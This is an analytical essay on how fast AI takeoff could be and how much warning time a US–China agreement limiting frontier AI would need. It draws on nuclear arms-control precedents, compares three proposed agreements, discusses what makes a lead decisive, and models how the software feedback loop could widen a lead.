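# Takeoff speed and the warning time a US–China AI agreement needs

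## What warning time is and why an agreement needs it

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI engineering to far surpassing human experts, and takeoff speed refers to how long that period lasts. Nobody knows how long it will be. The main reason to expect a short takeoff is the software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI research and that research produces better AI systems. This loop can continue without any additional chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that it may produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

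Takeoff speed matters to governments because it changes how much a lead matters. The United States and China develop most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, and the United States is ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if only the United States stopped developing frontier AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. In most industries, a follower can tolerate a six-month gap. In a short takeoff, AI could go most of the way from helping engineers to outclassing every human expert in that time. The leader could gain a decisive lead, one so large that the other side can no longer restore its position.

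If the United States and China agree to limit frontier AI, each will hold back only if it can learn of the other's cheating in time to respond. The most important kind of cheating is breakout, which means advancing past the agreed limits, secretly or openly, to gain a lead the other side cannot undo. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that states must catch a violator quickly as well as reliably, and gives three reasons why weak monitoring invites violations: it deters less, it makes a violator more likely to get away with it, and it frightens honest governments, since a state that doubts it would notice the other's violation has a motive to violate first.

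Baker's argument assumes that the two sides are in either a prisoner's dilemma or a low-trust assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, and monitoring helps by making cheating fail. In a low-trust assurance game, each side prefers to comply if it is confident that the other will too, so fear of cheating can end the agreement even if neither side has cheated.

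### The timing test

Breakout time (B) runs from the start of a violation to a decisive lead. Detection delay (D) runs from the start of the violation to a finding the other side believes. Response time (R) runs from that finding to a countermeasure that works, and it includes the time a government spends deciding. The answer comes in time if

D + R < B

Detection delay plus response time must be shorter than breakout time (D + R < B). The warning time is the breakout time that remains when the other side detects the violation (B − D), so it must be longer than the response time. Equivalently, the other side must detect the violation within the response window, which is breakout time minus response time (B − R).

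Suppose, using invented numbers, that a breakout takes 12 months and a response takes 5. The response window is then 7 months. If inspectors need 4 months to establish a violation, the warning time is 8 months and the injured side has 3 to spare. Now suppose a faster takeoff halves the breakout time to 6 months. The response still takes 5 months, because governments do not deliberate any faster when AI research speeds up, so the response window shrinks to 1 month. Inspectors who still need 4 months would establish the violation 3 months too late. If the breakout time falls to 4 months, the window is negative, and even an inspector who noticed the violation on its first day would be too late.

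Better monitoring shortens only the detection delay (D), so it is not enough when the response time (R) alone exceeds the breakout time (B). The parties then have to lengthen B, by writing limits that leave a violator further from a decisive lead, or shorten R, by preparing the response in advance. Better monitoring also does little against an open breakout, in which a country announces that it is leaving the agreement and races ahead. D is then close to zero, and the other country can respond in time only if R is shorter than B.

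The detection delay ends when the other side believes the finding firmly enough to act on it. An odd rise in a data centre's electricity use does not end the delay, because intelligence analysts may argue about it for months and the accused government will have an innocent explanation. Breakout time is counted from the start of the violation and excludes any lawful preparation, so a country that has spent three permitted years accumulating chips and ideas has a shorter breakout time than one that has not.

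An agreement must also pass the test whichever country is the suspected violator. The leader starts closer to a decisive lead, while the follower must first catch up, so their breakout times will differ. The responses they can mount may differ too.

### Where the test comes from

Arms-control negotiators worked out this reasoning decades ago. In 1988, the US Senate was considering the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator, told senators that the Reagan administration considered verification effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant breach of the limits in time to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. This is the timing test with an allowance for small violations, which could go undetected on the view that a few hidden missiles would not alter the balance.

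In the debate over the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, breakout time meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, the Obama administration estimated it at two to three months and wanted at least a year. American officials argued that a year would leave time to detect an attempt to build a bomb and respond with sanctions or force. Negotiators then worked backwards from that target to the terms, which let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges and keep a stock of 300 kilograms enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. The parties to an AI agreement would likewise partly determine breakout time by choosing what to permit.

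The one-year figure applied to a dash at Iran's declared plants. A secret enrichment plant would have had its own timeline. AI agreements face the same division between declared compute (the chips and data centres that both sides know of and can inspect) and hidden projects that use undeclared chips.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities around the world, bases its timeliness goals for detection on how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. Its safeguards glossary lists this "conversion time" for each kind of material.

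| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium, natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors must look more often where the material is closer to a weapon, which is sensible. But the goals are looser than the timing test requires. A state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in ten days, while the goal for detection is a month. In the other rows, the goal is about as long as the slowest conversion, which leaves no time to respond. The agency justifies its goals partly by arguing that the risk of early detection may deter a state even if nobody could promise to stop it. A government that copied these ratios into an AI agreement would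 learn of a breakout at about the time it succeeded. The goals also concern material that states have declared, and as Baker recounts, the agency's earlier safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared sites.

Technical figures like these narrow the choice of a standard but do not settle it. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, but each one was also a chance to spy. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert, and that each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate. The negotiators never agreed on a number, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground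 tests. Whoever sets a warning time for AI will have to make a similar judgement with less experience to go on.

### What carries over to AI

The same arithmetic applies to AI, because it doesn't depend on what the violator is building. The practice of monitoring a physical bottleneck also applies. Baker explains that inspectors track uranium and plutonium because obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step towards a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Frontier AI has a comparable bottleneck in specialised chips. Developers need thousands of them, and only a few companies can design or manufacture them.

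Chips are harder to interpret than missiles, though. Daley places the large training cluster somewhere between a missile silo, which is big, immobile and has one purpose, and a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Outsiders can observe a cluster's heavy power use, cooling and networking, but the same chips may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. An inspector who knows where the chips are still has to find out what they are doing, and may learn valuable secrets in the process.

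Other parts of the nuclear precedent do not transfer to AI. The IAEA can work with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent figure for AI. Most proposals count the computation used to train a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. The figure would also change over time, since better algorithms get more capability from the same computation. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new capabilities from extra computation while in use, with no new training run for a monitor to notice. For AI, warning time ends at a decisive lead instead of a known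 weight of material, and someone has to judge what counts as decisive.

Software can also be copied. Inspectors who discover diverted plutonium can, at least in principle, recover it, but a training run produces a file, and a violator who has sent a copy to a second site keeps it even if the first site is shut down. Copying lengthens the response time in the timing test. Shutting down one data centre may be enough before the model is copied, but afterwards the other side must either deny the violator every cluster that could run it or build an equally capable model. Daley concludes that a regime which detects a prohibited run only after the violator has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He therefore wants monitoring during training and a rapid procedure for challenging a suspicious run.

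AI and uranium violations also differ in pace. Centrifuges work at a fairly steady rate, so half the time yields very roughly half the uranium. AI research under a software feedback loop may accelerate, in which case most of the gain would come late. Catching the violation in the first months would then prevent nearly all of the gain the violator hoped for, but catching it a few weeks past the deadline might prevent very little. If takeoff is fast, detecting a violation slightly late is worse for AI than for uranium.

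Daley sees a deeper limit to the analogy, which he calls methodological rather than strategic. Some nuclear treaties rested partly on parity, with each side accepting that the other could destroy it. If an AI race can end in a lasting monopoly, the two sides may have no comparable balance to settle on, and good verification cannot create the shared interest in restraint that they would lack.

### Three proposed agreements

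The warning time an agreement needs depends on what the agreement permits. Three proposals cover most of the range, from a long halt to a requirement only to give notice.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, propose the halt. They believe that developers are not on track to control superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building it, potentially for decades. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training some existing models took more than the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about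 5 × 10²⁴. People could go on using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

The coalition would also locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor their use. Research towards superintelligence would be illegal, with interviews and whistleblowers helping to check compliance. The plan would give up the American lead, which its proposers acknowledge is a drawback. They also accept that advances in AI could weaken the plan.

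A halt makes violations comparatively easy to define, since any large unapproved training run is one. But it must keep passing the timing test for as long as it lasts. Models still in use could also help a violator with its research from the first day.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group under Daniel Kokotajlo, prefers controlled progress. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, sets out the steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing chips, and move them into licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. The planners expect to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips and to need one or two years to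 prepare the monitoring technology.

From the early 2030s, companies train stronger systems inside these centres. Both countries follow the same ceiling on capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s, they pause development when AI is about as capable as the best human minds, and use those systems to work on AI safety. If that work succeeds, which the planners think could happen around 2040, development continues towards superintelligence.

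The remaining 1.5 per cent of chips is the obvious place to cheat. The planners calculate that a hidden project of that size would need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead, which is one reason they want to finish within a decade or two. Another is that arms-control agreements tend not to last. Astral Codex Ten cites the Iran deal, which survived barely two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which expired in 2026.

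Under the rising ceiling, both countries would have AI as able as their best researchers by the mid-2030s, and a breakout from that level should take less time than one from today's. A detection delay that was short enough when the agreement began may then be too long. In reply to a proposal for tighter secrecy, one reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement worried that if researchers found an extremely efficient algorithm for superintelligence and both governments knew of it, each could run it on hidden chips without the other knowing. Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. How well these work directly affects breakout time, but they are harder to verify than a count of chips.

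Daley's proposal, the mildest of the three, limits surprise but not capability. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips, and would carry out such runs only under monitoring. Laboratories and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could request access to a site when the evidence suggested a violation. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of reciprocal market access.

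Since a declared run of any size would be lawful, a country could openly pursue a decisive lead, and the warning would mainly give its rival time to speed up its own work. Daley argues that this bargain makes sense only if both sides expect development to continue and neither expects a small temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a lead can become decisive, the leader gives up a great deal by agreeing to give warning, so it has little reason to join. The agreement is therefore easiest to reach if takeoff is slow, which is also when warning is least valuable.

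### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The US and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. They held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in September 2026, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after a three-day summit in Washington, they announced a further dialogue for November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for AI.

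Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A working channel might save time in a crisis by letting one government quickly present its evidence to the other. It would do little to shorten detection delay, because a government in the middle of a secret breakout will not report itself.

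US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech in New York in November that the purpose of the dialogue was to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to communicate about serious incidents, with no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not include that point, but says Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither account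 mentions a separate November session of the dialogue. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Competition over chips continued throughout. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, AsiaOne reported, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese entities can rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

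## Deciding what counts as a decisive lead

Estimating breakout time requires a definition of "decisive". The usual term is "decisive strategic advantage", which Bostrom (2014) used in *Superintelligence* for an advantage great enough to let its holder dominate the world. An agreement needs a lower threshold, because a government has lost once it can no longer restore its position, and that could happen well before anyone dominated the world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the concept is relative, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The threshold therefore depends on the rival's defences as well as the violator's AI.

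### Four end points

The earliest point that could count as a decisive lead is when the violator's AI passes the level at which its rival paused. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses this threshold in the main example of its economic model of a pause between a leading and a following AI power. The threshold suits a follower that cheats but makes no sense for a leader that cheats, because the leader is already ahead. If the two countries are equally capable, it gives a breakout time of zero, because any secret progress puts the violator ahead.

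The parties could instead define a decisive lead as one of a fixed size, such as the progress a full-speed takeoff makes in its first six or twelve months. Gan tries several sizes for countries of equal capability, from six months up to the whole 18-month takeoff, and treats the choice of size as an assumption.

A later end point is reaching superintelligence before the rival does. Gan uses a slightly lower threshold, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A country that gets there three months later has lost only if the first country used those months to stop it. Gan's baseline estimates of catastrophe risk assume that the first arrival ends the danger from both programmes, for example because the leading country intervenes against the other's programme, but Gan acknowledges that the model does not establish this.

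The most demanding end point is military. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines a decisive advantage as a state's ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

Gan's calibration shows how much depends on which lead counts as decisive. The follower starts six months behind. Both countries agree to a 36-month pause, during which their chip stocks keep doubling every six months. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader doesn't notice until the pause ends.

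| End point | When the cheating follower reaches it |
|---|---|
| Passing the paused leader | Month 12 |
| Leading by six months of full-speed progress | About month 28 |
| Leading by nine months of full-speed progress | About month 34 |
| Leading by twelve months of full-speed progress | Never |
| Surpassing human scientists in every field before the leader does | Never |

Gan reports the times for passing the leader and for the race to top-level AI. The figures for leads of a fixed size follow from the same equations.

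The follower spends about two years in front but loses the final race because it depends on the leader's ideas, which supply 81 per cent of its initial progress. Once it is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the pace the leader would manage at the same capability and date. The leader restarts with 64 times the chips it had when the pause began, gets through the whole takeoff in under four months and finishes first, at month 39.6.

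In this calibration, a follower's breakout is decisive only if the follower can use a temporary lead to do something the leader cannot later undo. Gan acknowledges this, but the main example assumes that the leader loses its position if it is overtaken. That assumption also helps determine the last date at which an agreement still works.

A stronger follower, with research capacity equal to the leader's, would pass the leader in 4.4 months. By the same equations, it would finish the takeoff at about month 20, while the leader was still waiting.

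### Why a lead might become power quickly

Bostrom thought a lead of months might be decisive, because a machine that reached strong superintelligence that far ahead of any other might have time to suppress its competitors. He also expected progress to accelerate once machines did most of the work of improving themselves, which would make this outcome more likely "even if the takeoff is not fast".

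In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) claims that several times in the past three centuries, the strongest country could have beaten the entire world of thirty years earlier. The Germany of 1939 would have overwhelmed the combined forces of 1910, and iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI brings something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 times the speed, a three-year lead should give the advantage that thirty years would have given then. At 100 times the speed, a lead of about four months should be enough. By this arithmetic, a six-month lead is decisive only if change comes at least 60 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

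In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later conceded that he was wrong about how easily a leader could keep its head start through the takeoff, but he still held that a lead of that length would probably be enough while it lasted. He also reported that Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose picture of gradual change he had started from, partly agreed with him. Christiano found it plausible that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he had doubts about companies and other small groups.

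The conversion from decades to months works only if everything speeds up at the same rate. Germany's advantage over the world of 1910 came from aircraft, tanks and trained crews as well as ideas. If AI makes research a hundred times faster but shipbuilding only twice as fast, a country with a six-month lead will design far more ships than it can build in that time. Also, none of the countries in these comparisons faced an opponent with nuclear weapons.

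Cyber operations avoid the hardware problem, since a better AI model can look for flaws in a rival's systems as soon as it exists. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon is sceptical of most claims about AI and military dominance, but takes the one about cyber operations seriously. A country that could find every intrusion in its own networks while disabling its opponent's communications and targeting would gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least in the short run, though Fearon does not know whether this is realistic.

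Industrial growth could give a country a decisive lead without any fighting. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economy in which AI and robots can do all work. Output then buys more labour, which produces more output, so growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. In the essay's simplest model, output after time t is Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The denominator approaches zero sooner for a country that starts larger, so its share of world output keeps rising.

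This result may not hold when countries trade, because if the leader has less than half of world output, the others can trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a comparable gain would take the American share to about 70 per cent. Copying is a bigger obstacle, and the essay tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow everyone else only through a determined, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. A commenter on its LessWrong version was more confident, expecting leaks and spying to decline once AI systems replaced human researchers. But asked in effect how long a head start a small country would need, even this commenter answered "Years definitely, months maybe".

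*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), simulated head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months over 20 years, using thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some runs, copying and slow investment eroded the lead. In others, the leader's wider use of AI improved its technology or paid for more hardware, and a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. This could happen without any software feedback loop. An economic breakout would therefore probably leave years to respond. But Sytsma also found that a follower's countermeasures work much better while the gap is small, so a government that waited until the dominance was obvious would respond too late.

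### Nuclear retaliation as a limit

A country whose nuclear weapons can survive a first attack can hold off a far stronger opponent. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent as many people as the United States. The United States has thousands more warheads but still cannot safely invade. Fearon expects that a country with much better AI would also be unable to take over a nuclear-armed rival, even after enormous economic growth.

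An attacker would have to destroy the rival's weapons, cut the links between the rival's leaders and those weapons, or intercept its missiles to escape retaliation. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the difficulties with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

Submarines are the hardest target. An attacker has to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Each can carry up to 200 warheads, so a single survivor could make the attack a disaster. AI might help find submarines by picking out faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could respond with jamming, decoys and recordings of submarine noise.

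Missile launchers that travel by road are more exposed, because AI is well suited to searching satellite images for them. But netting, decoy vehicles and faster driving are cheap countermeasures that don't require advanced AI.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also doubt that a leader would trust such a capability. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target, and a president would have to launch hundreds or perhaps thousands of warheads relying on an AI system to have found everything. Fearon adds that even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by sea or land. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND analyst Edward Geist goes further, arguing that AI may help the side that is hiding by making deception more effective.

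Pimpale (2026) makes the opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that nuclear forces have been protected more by the expense of countering them than by physical limits. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, defence costs more than attack. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile's stays the same, defence becomes cheaper. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A leader could then afford radar satellites that detect submarine wakes, lasers that search up to 200 metres below the surface, underwater drones that follow each submarine, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The rival could build more missiles and submarines, but each would cost it more than the leader spent on countering it.

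The tenfold figure looks optimistic given Pimpale's own evidence, the accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, production would still cost 31 to 51 per cent of the original total, so costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require cheaper parts and assembly. Pimpale expects parts to get cheaper, because much of their price reflects engineering and testing, and expects larger savings on defence equipment than on commercial products.

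The risk of a scientific surprise is harder to dismiss. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI made undersea-sensing research ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress, and the US Navy would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines. They do not forecast such a speed-up, but their example shows why today's confidence in submarines may not last through an agreement like Plan A, which is meant to run until 2040.

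### From better AI to an irreversible position

A better AI model gives a country an irreversible advantage only after several further steps. Nobody has measured how long most of these steps take, so the times given here are rough judgements.

| Step | Rough time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Using better AI for hacking and intelligence analysis | Weeks to months | Software can run on existing computers and data |
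| Designing new sensors and weapons | Months to years | How far AI speeds up physical experiments |
| Building them in quantity | Years | Factories, launches and supply chains |
| Preparing armed forces to use them | Months to years | Testing, training and changes of doctrine |
| Overcoming the rival's countermeasures | Months to years | Decoys are quick to make; new submarines are not |
| Using the advantage or threatening to | Unpredictable | A political decision under great uncertainty |

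Hacking is fast, but its victims can usually recover. Fearon expects that an attack on a nuclear command network would disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would then have to attack physically or overthrow the government. Most of the steps to making an advantage permanent are slow. Sytsma gives construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. AI and robots may shorten these, but a leader that needs new industry before it can build new weapons would still need a long time. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it.

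Hardware also gives the other side more warning. Winter-Levy points out that a rival can see someone filling the ocean with sensors or building a large missile defence system, but may see nothing when AI suddenly improves the analysis of intelligence that a country already collects. He considers it critical whether threatened states can adapt as fast as AI progress turns into advantage. If they adapt more slowly, there is a dangerous period, even if it is temporary.

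The most worrying fast route would use existing weapons. The leading country might locate its rival's launchers with better analysis, blind its command network for a few days and strike with its present arsenal. Preparation might take only months because nothing new would have to be built. The attack would still be a gamble, since nobody could test it beforehand and AI may not have found the rival's submarines. It looks unlikely, but a government could not safely rule it out when setting a warning time, because a mistake would be fatal.

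A temporary lead could also permanently settle a smaller contest. Fearon suggests that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Nuclear deterrence protects a country's survival much more reliably than it protects distant or disputed territory. If Washington regarded the loss of Taiwan as an irreversible defeat, a Chinese lead would become decisive for Washington long before China could defeat the American nuclear arsenal.

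The choice of end point should therefore depend on what each government is trying to protect and how it plans to respond. If it plans to restart its own AI programme, the end point should be the last date on which restarting would still restore its position. In Gan's calibration, that date falls after the follower has taken the lead. A government could still use the moment it is overtaken as the end point, which would leave a safety margin against unforeseen uses of a temporary lead. That would shorten the calculated breakout time and require faster detection.

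### What Beijing believes about a lead of months

Governments will act on the end point they believe in, whether or not it is correct. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that fear of an AI-enabled disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise treats beliefs about technological progress as a separate influence on the nuclear risks countries will take. More hopefully, Pruet and colleagues point out that a country has less reason to strike first if it believes it has time to respond.

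The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which sent some economies far ahead of others, and describes the Trump administration's aim as American dominance. This is a claim about growth and technological leadership, and the administration could hold it without believing that a lead of months would be irreversible.

Beijing's view is less clear. Plan A assumes that China will want an agreement because it will fear losing its power as the American lead grows. The blogger 1a3orn disputes this in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which puts the current American lead at perhaps eight months. 1a3orn is unsure whether the lead will grow, whether takeoff will be fast enough for an eight-month lead to bring general dominance, and whether China would recognise the danger even if both were true. 1a3orn argues that a rising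 and confident power is unlikely to conclude within a few years that only one of the most invasive agreements in history can save it.

In its reply, the AI Futures Project concedes that the case for expecting China to want an agreement would be much weaker if China caught up, or failed to realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement, since the country falling behind generally has the most to gain from one. 1a3orn accepted this answer.

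The reply is more convincing if China catches up than if it stays behind and is unworried. In the second case neither government feels much pressure, because the United States is ahead and China does not think the lead matters. Neither 1a3orn nor the reply cites Chinese officials or documents, so both are guessing from outside. Xi's public call in November for cooperation on AI safety risks does not settle the disagreement, because a government can worry about accidents or loss of control without fearing a rival's eight-month lead.

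China may also have good reasons for confidence. 1a3orn lists fields in which China leads the United States, including industrial robots, batteries, power plants, drones and most metals. These fields matter most in the slow steps, where a country has to mass-produce equipment from designs. A Chinese lead in AI might therefore become military power faster than an American lead of the same length, and an American lead might take longer to become decisive than Washington expects.

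## Estimating how fast a lead grows during takeoff

A follower that is six months behind reaches each level of AI capability six months after the leader. The capability gap between them depends on how much progress the leader makes in those six months. If research moves at a steady pace, the gap stays about the same. If the software feedback loop accelerates research, the gap widens even though the follower is still only six months behind.

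### How the feedback loop works

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes this loop. It begins when AI systems can do every task in AI research, from choosing questions to running experiments and interpreting them. Training a system takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that enough chips to train a frontier model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected that number to reach many millions within a few years.

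These copies look for better software, meaning algorithms, training methods, data and the tools built around a model. Better software lets the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, which then do the next round of research. Progress may be slow at first. If an AI system needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people. But the copies would be working on problems like reducing that computation time.

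The loop has to overcome diminishing returns, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two systems need three months for the first of these, and four systems need four and a half months for the second. Progress slows down although the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half, and every later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. By this arithmetic, efficiency would become infinite at month 8, but physical limits would stop the growth earlier, though nobody knows how much earlier.

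A single number, r, captures the balance between the two forces. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. To double software once, researchers must multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the last. But the AI workforce is also twice as large as it was. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the change in time:

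time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. Each doubling is quicker than the last if r is above 1, and slower if r is below 1. In the imaginary example, r is about 1.7 in the version that speeds up and about 0.6 in the version that slows down.

Eth and Davidson count a doubling when the number of copies doubles, or when quality improves enough to add as much to the AI workforce's total output as doubling the copies would.

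### What happens to a six-month lead

Suppose r is 1.5 and the leader's first doubling takes three months. Each doubling then takes 0.79 times as long as the one before. The second takes 2.4 months, the third 1.9 months, and the tenth 11 days. The follower goes through the same process with the same number of chips, but starts six months later.

When the follower starts, the leader has completed 2.3 doublings, so its AI workforce can do about 5 times as much research. The leader completes its tenth doubling at month 13.1. By then the follower has completed 2.9, so the leader is ahead by 7.1 doublings, or a factor of about 137.

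| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Lead at month 6 | Lead at month 13.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 1.8 doublings (3.4 times) | 1.1 doublings (2.1 times) |
| 1 | The same | 2 doublings (4 times) | 2 doublings (4 times) |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 2.3 doublings (5 times) | 7.1 doublings (137 times) |

The three cases look similar at month 6. A government that had seen only the first six months of its rival's progress would struggle to tell whether the lead was about to grow rapidly or shrink, especially as nobody can measure software progress to within a fraction of a doubling. It would have to set its warning time before it knew which case it was in.

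The example leaves out diffusion, which helps the follower, and limits on experiments, which slow both sides. It also assumes that both sides have equal chips. If the follower had half the leader's research capacity, its first doubling would take six months, and the lead at month 13.1 would be about 440-fold.

Even a 137-fold lead can be temporary. The follower completes its own tenth doubling at month 19.1, and if software cannot improve any further by then, the two countries are level again. The leader would have had an enormous advantage in AI research for a few months, and whether that is decisive depends on what the leader could do in those months.

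Gan's takeoff model reaches a similar result under different assumptions. It assumes that the number of chips doubles every six months, but that quadrupling the chips used for research only doubles its pace. It also assumes that AI that surpasses human scientists in every field does research ten times as fast as AI that has just automated engineering, given the same chips. In the model, the leader takes 15 months to get halfway from automating engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and only three months to get the rest of the way.

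By Gan's equations, a follower that repeats the leader's path six months later starts out behind by 6 per cent of the total distance. It is 20 per cent behind at month 12 and 71 per cent behind when the leader finishes at month 18. For Gan's slow case, a 36-month takeoff, the same calculation still leaves the follower 60 per cent behind at the end, because most of the progress comes late there too. The gap therefore still becomes large in a longer takeoff, though governments have more time before it does.

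### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson put the doubling time of AI software efficiency at about six months, midway between two figures for language models. Training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, while the cost of running a model of given quality halved about every four months, partly because hardware got cheaper.

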